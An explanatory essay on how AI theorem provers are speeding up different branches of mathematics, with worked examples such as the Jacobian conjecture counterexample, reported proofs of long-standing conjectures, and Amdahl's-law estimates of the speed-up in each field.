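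Results are easier to check in some fields than in others. A counterexample may take a few lines of arithmetic to confirm, while only a handful of people may be able to check a long proof in a specialized field. Formal proofs help only if the statement is easy to write in Lean, which depends on how much of the field Mathlib covers. Google DeepMind's prover could attempt only Erdős problems that already had a formal statement.

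How much a prover speeds up a field also depends on whether the field's next results require new definitions. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the control theorist Eduardo Sontag cites Arthur Cayley, who generalized the study of permutations into the concept of a group. This let mathematicians ask questions they could not have asked before. Sontag argues that nobody creates such frameworks on demand, and that abstractions often come decades before their applications.

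### Solving problems and building theories

In his 2000 essay "The Two Cultures of Mathematics", Timothy Gowers distinguished mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems from those who mainly want to build and understand theories. Combinatorics was his main example of a problem-solving field. Its ideas are often general methods rather than famous theorems, so outsiders may mistake it for a collection of unrelated puzzles.

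An argument by Erdős illustrates such a method. Suppose we draw 100 dots, join every pair with a line, and toss a coin to colour each line red or blue. Any 10 dots have 45 lines between them, so the chance that all 45 get the same colour is 2/2⁴⁵. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 dots, so the average number of single-colour groups is about 0.98. Since this average is below 1, at least one colouring has no such group. The result itself hardly matters, but mathematicians have used the same method on a huge number of other problems.

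Provers will probably help problem-solving fields more than theory-building ones. Problems in problem-solving fields need little background to state, and a short, clever argument may be enough to solve them. In a theory-building field, the main advance may be a definition, and a prover that only works on statements it is given doesn't supply definitions.

However, provers now also use heavy theory. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* notes that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in the plane, relied on class field theory, a specialized part of number theory. Bloom credits the model with patience and knowledge of "a vast array of technical machinery". Alpöge writes that his proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains far more mathematics than he had imagined it would need when he was a student.

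This refutes the simple version of the argument, that AI can solve puzzles but cannot handle theory, but it doesn't show that provers can build theories. According to Understanding AI, Terence Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Nobody yet knows which the proof contains, though a new connection would be less surprising from a system trained on all the existing theories.

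In *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026), Vincent Runge of Université Paris-Saclay defines a machine's "horizon" as the set of statements it can prove with a given probability on a given budget. GPT-6 Astra solved Problem 74 on FrontierMath Erdős every time, so that problem seems to be well within its horizon. Runge expects machines to fill in the mathematics they can reach from what people already know, but thinks some original ideas will still lie outside the horizon. Once someone adds such an idea, the machine can reach further. If he is right, a prover will speed up a field greatly for a while, and then progress will depend more on new ideas.

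### Combinatorics

Combinatorics has precise problems, many of them easy to state in Lean, and often doesn't need new definitions. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it announced that the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which was about 50 years old. The conjecture says that if a network stays in one piece when any single line is removed, one can choose loops that together use every line exactly twice. On a cube, the loops around the six faces do this, because each edge borders two faces. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the prompt told the model not to give up.

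Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college, also found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they presented the problem as easier than it was. Price then gave each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until he had a plausible one.

For outsiders like Price, checking is already the bottleneck. Quanta Magazine reports that he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the final solutions, so he and Barreto have to find mathematicians who will. They found some for Erdős problem 1196, which led to a paper they wrote with Tao and others. But Bloom says people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that nobody has read or will read.

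Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics, says most of the ideas in his recent papers came from AI. He works to understand them, then simplifies and generalizes the proofs, and he believes his versions are easier to read than ChatGPT's. He is doing more mathematics than before and still enjoys it.

People can also build on the machines' methods. Soon after the unit distance disproof, Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture. Adding any two of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, or one to itself, gives 7 different sums, and multiplying them in the same way gives 9 different products. For 1, 2, 4 and 8 there are 10 sums but only 7 products. The conjecture says that a large set of n numbers must have close to n² different sums or close to n² different products. The four mathematicians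 found sets of real numbers with fewer of both, but the conjecture for whole numbers remains open.

Computers also do routine parts of the work. In April a team at Carnegie Mellon University solved an open problem in Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics that the coloured lines come from. The Decoder reports that the team combined programs that search through logical possibilities, code written by language models and formal checking. In 2000 Gowers predicted a brief "golden age" in which computers would do the boring work and people would concentrate on deeper ideas, and the team said this was the start of it.

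### Number theory

Number theory, the study of whole numbers and especially primes, has produced the most famous AI-made proofs, but reading them is hard work. OpenAI's October result on the zeros of the zeta function was easier to understand than most. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had worked through it within two weeks, and one called its implications "staggering". They found many familiar ideas in it. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says people had toyed with much of it but perhaps lacked the courage or foresight to put it together.

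The proof of the full hypothesis looked quite different to Keating at first glance. Maksym Radziwiłł, one of the experts who reviewed the October result, is disappointed with it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes him complaining that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all." James Maynard, also of Oxford, thinks it could be among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it.

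Saha, a number theorist, compares current models to a solid PhD student who never gets tired, which suggests a large gain in routine work. For major results, understanding now seems more likely than proving to be the limit, at least until somebody produces a readable version of the Riemann proof.

### Theorems that did not wait

During the 167 years that the Riemann hypothesis was unproved, number theorists kept working by assuming it and proving conditional theorems. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, says that whole areas of number theory and many doctoral theses assumed the hypothesis. The missing proof therefore held up much less work than the fame of the hypothesis suggests.

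Many conditional theorems depend on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the primes divide among remainders. For instance, of the 24 odd primes below 100, 11 leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and 13 leave remainder 3. The generalized hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to x with each remainder differs from its estimate by only about √x. The ordinary hypothesis is one case of the generalized one and doesn't imply the other cases (Naru News, *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

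A proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis would affect some theorems that rely on it more than others. Gary Miller's test for primes would no longer need an unproved assumption. In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood used a version of the hypothesis to show that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, a step toward the weak Goldbach conjecture. Ivan Vinogradov proved this without the hypothesis in 1937, so a proof of the hypothesis would add nothing to that result.

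Other theorems are still conditional because they need a wider version of the Riemann hypothesis. The decimal expansion of 1/7 is 0.142857142857…, which repeats after six digits, the longest possible cycle for 7. Nine of the 25 primes below 100, or 36%, have the longest possible cycle. Emil Artin conjectured that the share approaches about 37.4% as more primes are counted. Christopher Hooley proved this in 1967, assuming that the Riemann hypothesis holds for functions attached to certain larger number systems. Alpöge's proof doesn't cover those functions, so Hooley's theorem remains conditional unless somebody extends the proof to them.

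A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can make a theorem that assumes it unconditional, but it doesn't recover the hours spent proving that theorem or make the theorem's proof easier to understand. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile sees a larger gain if people also understand the proof of the hypothesis. In International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, he says it would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

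Computer scientists did the same with the Unique Games Conjecture. They used it to show that certain fast algorithms, such as the one that splits a network's dots into two groups, are the best possible. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) reports that the conjecture also inspired discoveries about foams and elections. One is a theorem that, among fair voting systems in which no single voter has much influence, majority rule is the least likely to have its result changed by random mistakes in recording the votes. This theorem has its own proof, so it would hold even if the conjecture were false.

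In 2018 computer scientists proved a weaker version of the conjecture, showing that it is hard to tell networks in which half the rules can hold at once from networks in which almost none can. The full conjecture makes the same claim with almost all the rules in place of half. If OpenAI's claimed proof is correct, the theorems that assumed the conjecture no longer depend on it, but the algorithms they describe don't change.

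Assuming a conjecture is risky, as the claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows. Waiting for a proof would have avoided this risk but delayed the many results that turned out to be useful.

### Theoretical computer science

Theoretical computer scientists also have many precise conjectures, and provers have started to settle them. On 6 November the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which dates from 2008 and concerns the limits of quantum computers.

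Votes of +1 or −1 illustrate the conjecture. The average of 101 votes doesn't multiply any votes together, and no single vote affects it much, but it usually stays close to 0 when the votes are random. The majority result is always +1 or −1, so it varies a lot, and a single vote usually has little effect on it. But writing the majority as a polynomial takes terms that multiply all 101 votes together. The conjecture says that if a polynomial's values stay between −1 and 1 and vary noticeably, and it multiplies only a few votes at a time, then some vote must have a large effect.

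If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer can be exponentially faster than an ordinary one only on problems with special structure, at least if we measure speed by how many times each has to read the input. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that the company's system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found a complete proof on the third day. David Turturean, who built the system, gave it the problem and checked the results. The proof has a Lean version but had not yet been independently peer reviewed.

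The proof took three days, and the question had been open for 18 years. This doesn't mean that computer science as a whole will go thousands of times faster, because Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had already formulated the question and worked out what a proof would imply for quantum computers. Someone who wants to ask a new question about quantum computers still has to formulate it and work out what an answer would imply.

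### Analysis and differential equations

Proofs in analysis often consist of long chains of estimates, each a limit on how large some quantity can get. This work takes skill and patience, so a prover that can run for a long time has an advantage. The best evidence is OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object.

The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study says Balaban's work had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He believes "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". On this view, the field had ideas about how to do the proof but too few people who could carry them out.

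The five physicists who assessed the proof said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and published the formal proof, about a million lines long, so outsiders can now test it. They don't claim to fully understand the written proof, which had still not appeared when Mint reported their decision.

Witten calls the proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. He expects the other half of the prize problem, the mass gap, to take much longer, because Balaban left nothing comparable to build on. Witten admits that he may be wrong about this. The same prover might therefore help a great deal with one question and very little with the next.

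### Algebraic geometry and topology

Algebraic geometry studies the shapes that polynomial equations define, and topology studies the properties that shapes keep when they are bent or stretched. Both depend heavily on large theories, so by Gowers's contrast they should gain less from a prover. However, almost anybody can check the clearest AI result in either field.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a point (x, y, z) into another point by means of polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches small volumes. If it is a constant other than zero, the map flattens nothing, and one can undo it near any point. The conjecture said that one could then undo the whole map with polynomials. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the counterexample that Alpöge posted in July:

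- new x = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- new y = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- new z = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer algebra program can confirm at once. But the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0). For the first point, 1 + xy is 0, so the three formulas give 0, −1 + 3 = 2 and 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. For the second, they give −16 + 16 = 0, 2 and 0. An inverse would have to send (0, 2, 0) back to both points, so no inverse exists.

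Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that it was "a big day". Others had verified the counterexample by the time he woke up in London the next morning. The problem suited a prover about as well as any research problem could, because the question was precise and the answer took almost no time to check.

It is probably not typical. When a result in these fields needs a new theory, somebody has to find the right definitions, and other people have to learn them. Mathlib probably also still lacks much of the standard theory. There is less evidence in topology. The First Proof problem that every system solved was one that people could solve quickly, and the proposed answer to Hopf's question was still unconfirmed in November.

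### Applied mathematics

Sontag expects AI to take over much of the incremental work in applied mathematics, such as extending a theorem to slightly weaker assumptions, checking technical lemmas and exploring how a model behaves with different parameters. These are precise tasks, and researchers publish many papers on them.

But a theorem about a model is useful only if the model fits the world. Suppose an engineer has a proof that a robot arm stays stable if a friction coefficient is below 0.3. A prover might extend this to 0.35 in an hour. If she doesn't know the arm's actual friction, or if the model leaves out the arm's bending, she still needs weeks of measurements and modelling.

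Nee and colleagues think automation in computational physics works best for checking equations and code, and often helps with numerical accuracy. Deciding whether the approximations fit the physical situation, or whether another explanation is better, still depends heavily on expert judgement. Faster proofs therefore affect a smaller part of the work in applied mathematics than in combinatorics.

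### Estimates by field

The estimates below use Amdahl's law and assume a prover 100 times faster than people. The shares of time spent on proving and the hours of new checking are guesses, informed by the cases above. The speed-up is the gain in output per hour if people keep doing the same kind of projects and AI helps with nothing else. Help with other tasks would raise every speed-up.

The estimates depend heavily on the guesses about checking. In number theory, 10 hours of new checking per 100 hours of old work would give a speed-up of 1.7, and 30 hours would give 1.2. The estimates don't predict when somebody will solve a famous problem, which people have been bad at forecasting. According to Understanding AI, expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026, and Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof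 of the Riemann hypothesis.

| Field | Proving, share of time | New checking, per 100 old hours | Speed-up | Likely limiting task with a strong prover | Confidence in the limiting task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 60% | 10 hours | 2.0 | checking results and deciding which ones matter | medium |
| Number theory | 50% | 20 hours | 1.4 | understanding long proofs | medium |
| Theoretical computer science | 50% | 10 hours | 1.7 | asking new questions and checking claims | low to medium |
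| Analysis and differential equations | 55% | 20 hours | 1.5 | checking and explaining long arguments | medium |
| Algebraic geometry and topology | 35% | 20 hours | 1.2 | finding definitions and building theory | low, especially for topology |
| Applied mathematics | 25% | 5 hours | 1.2 | modelling and testing against data | medium |
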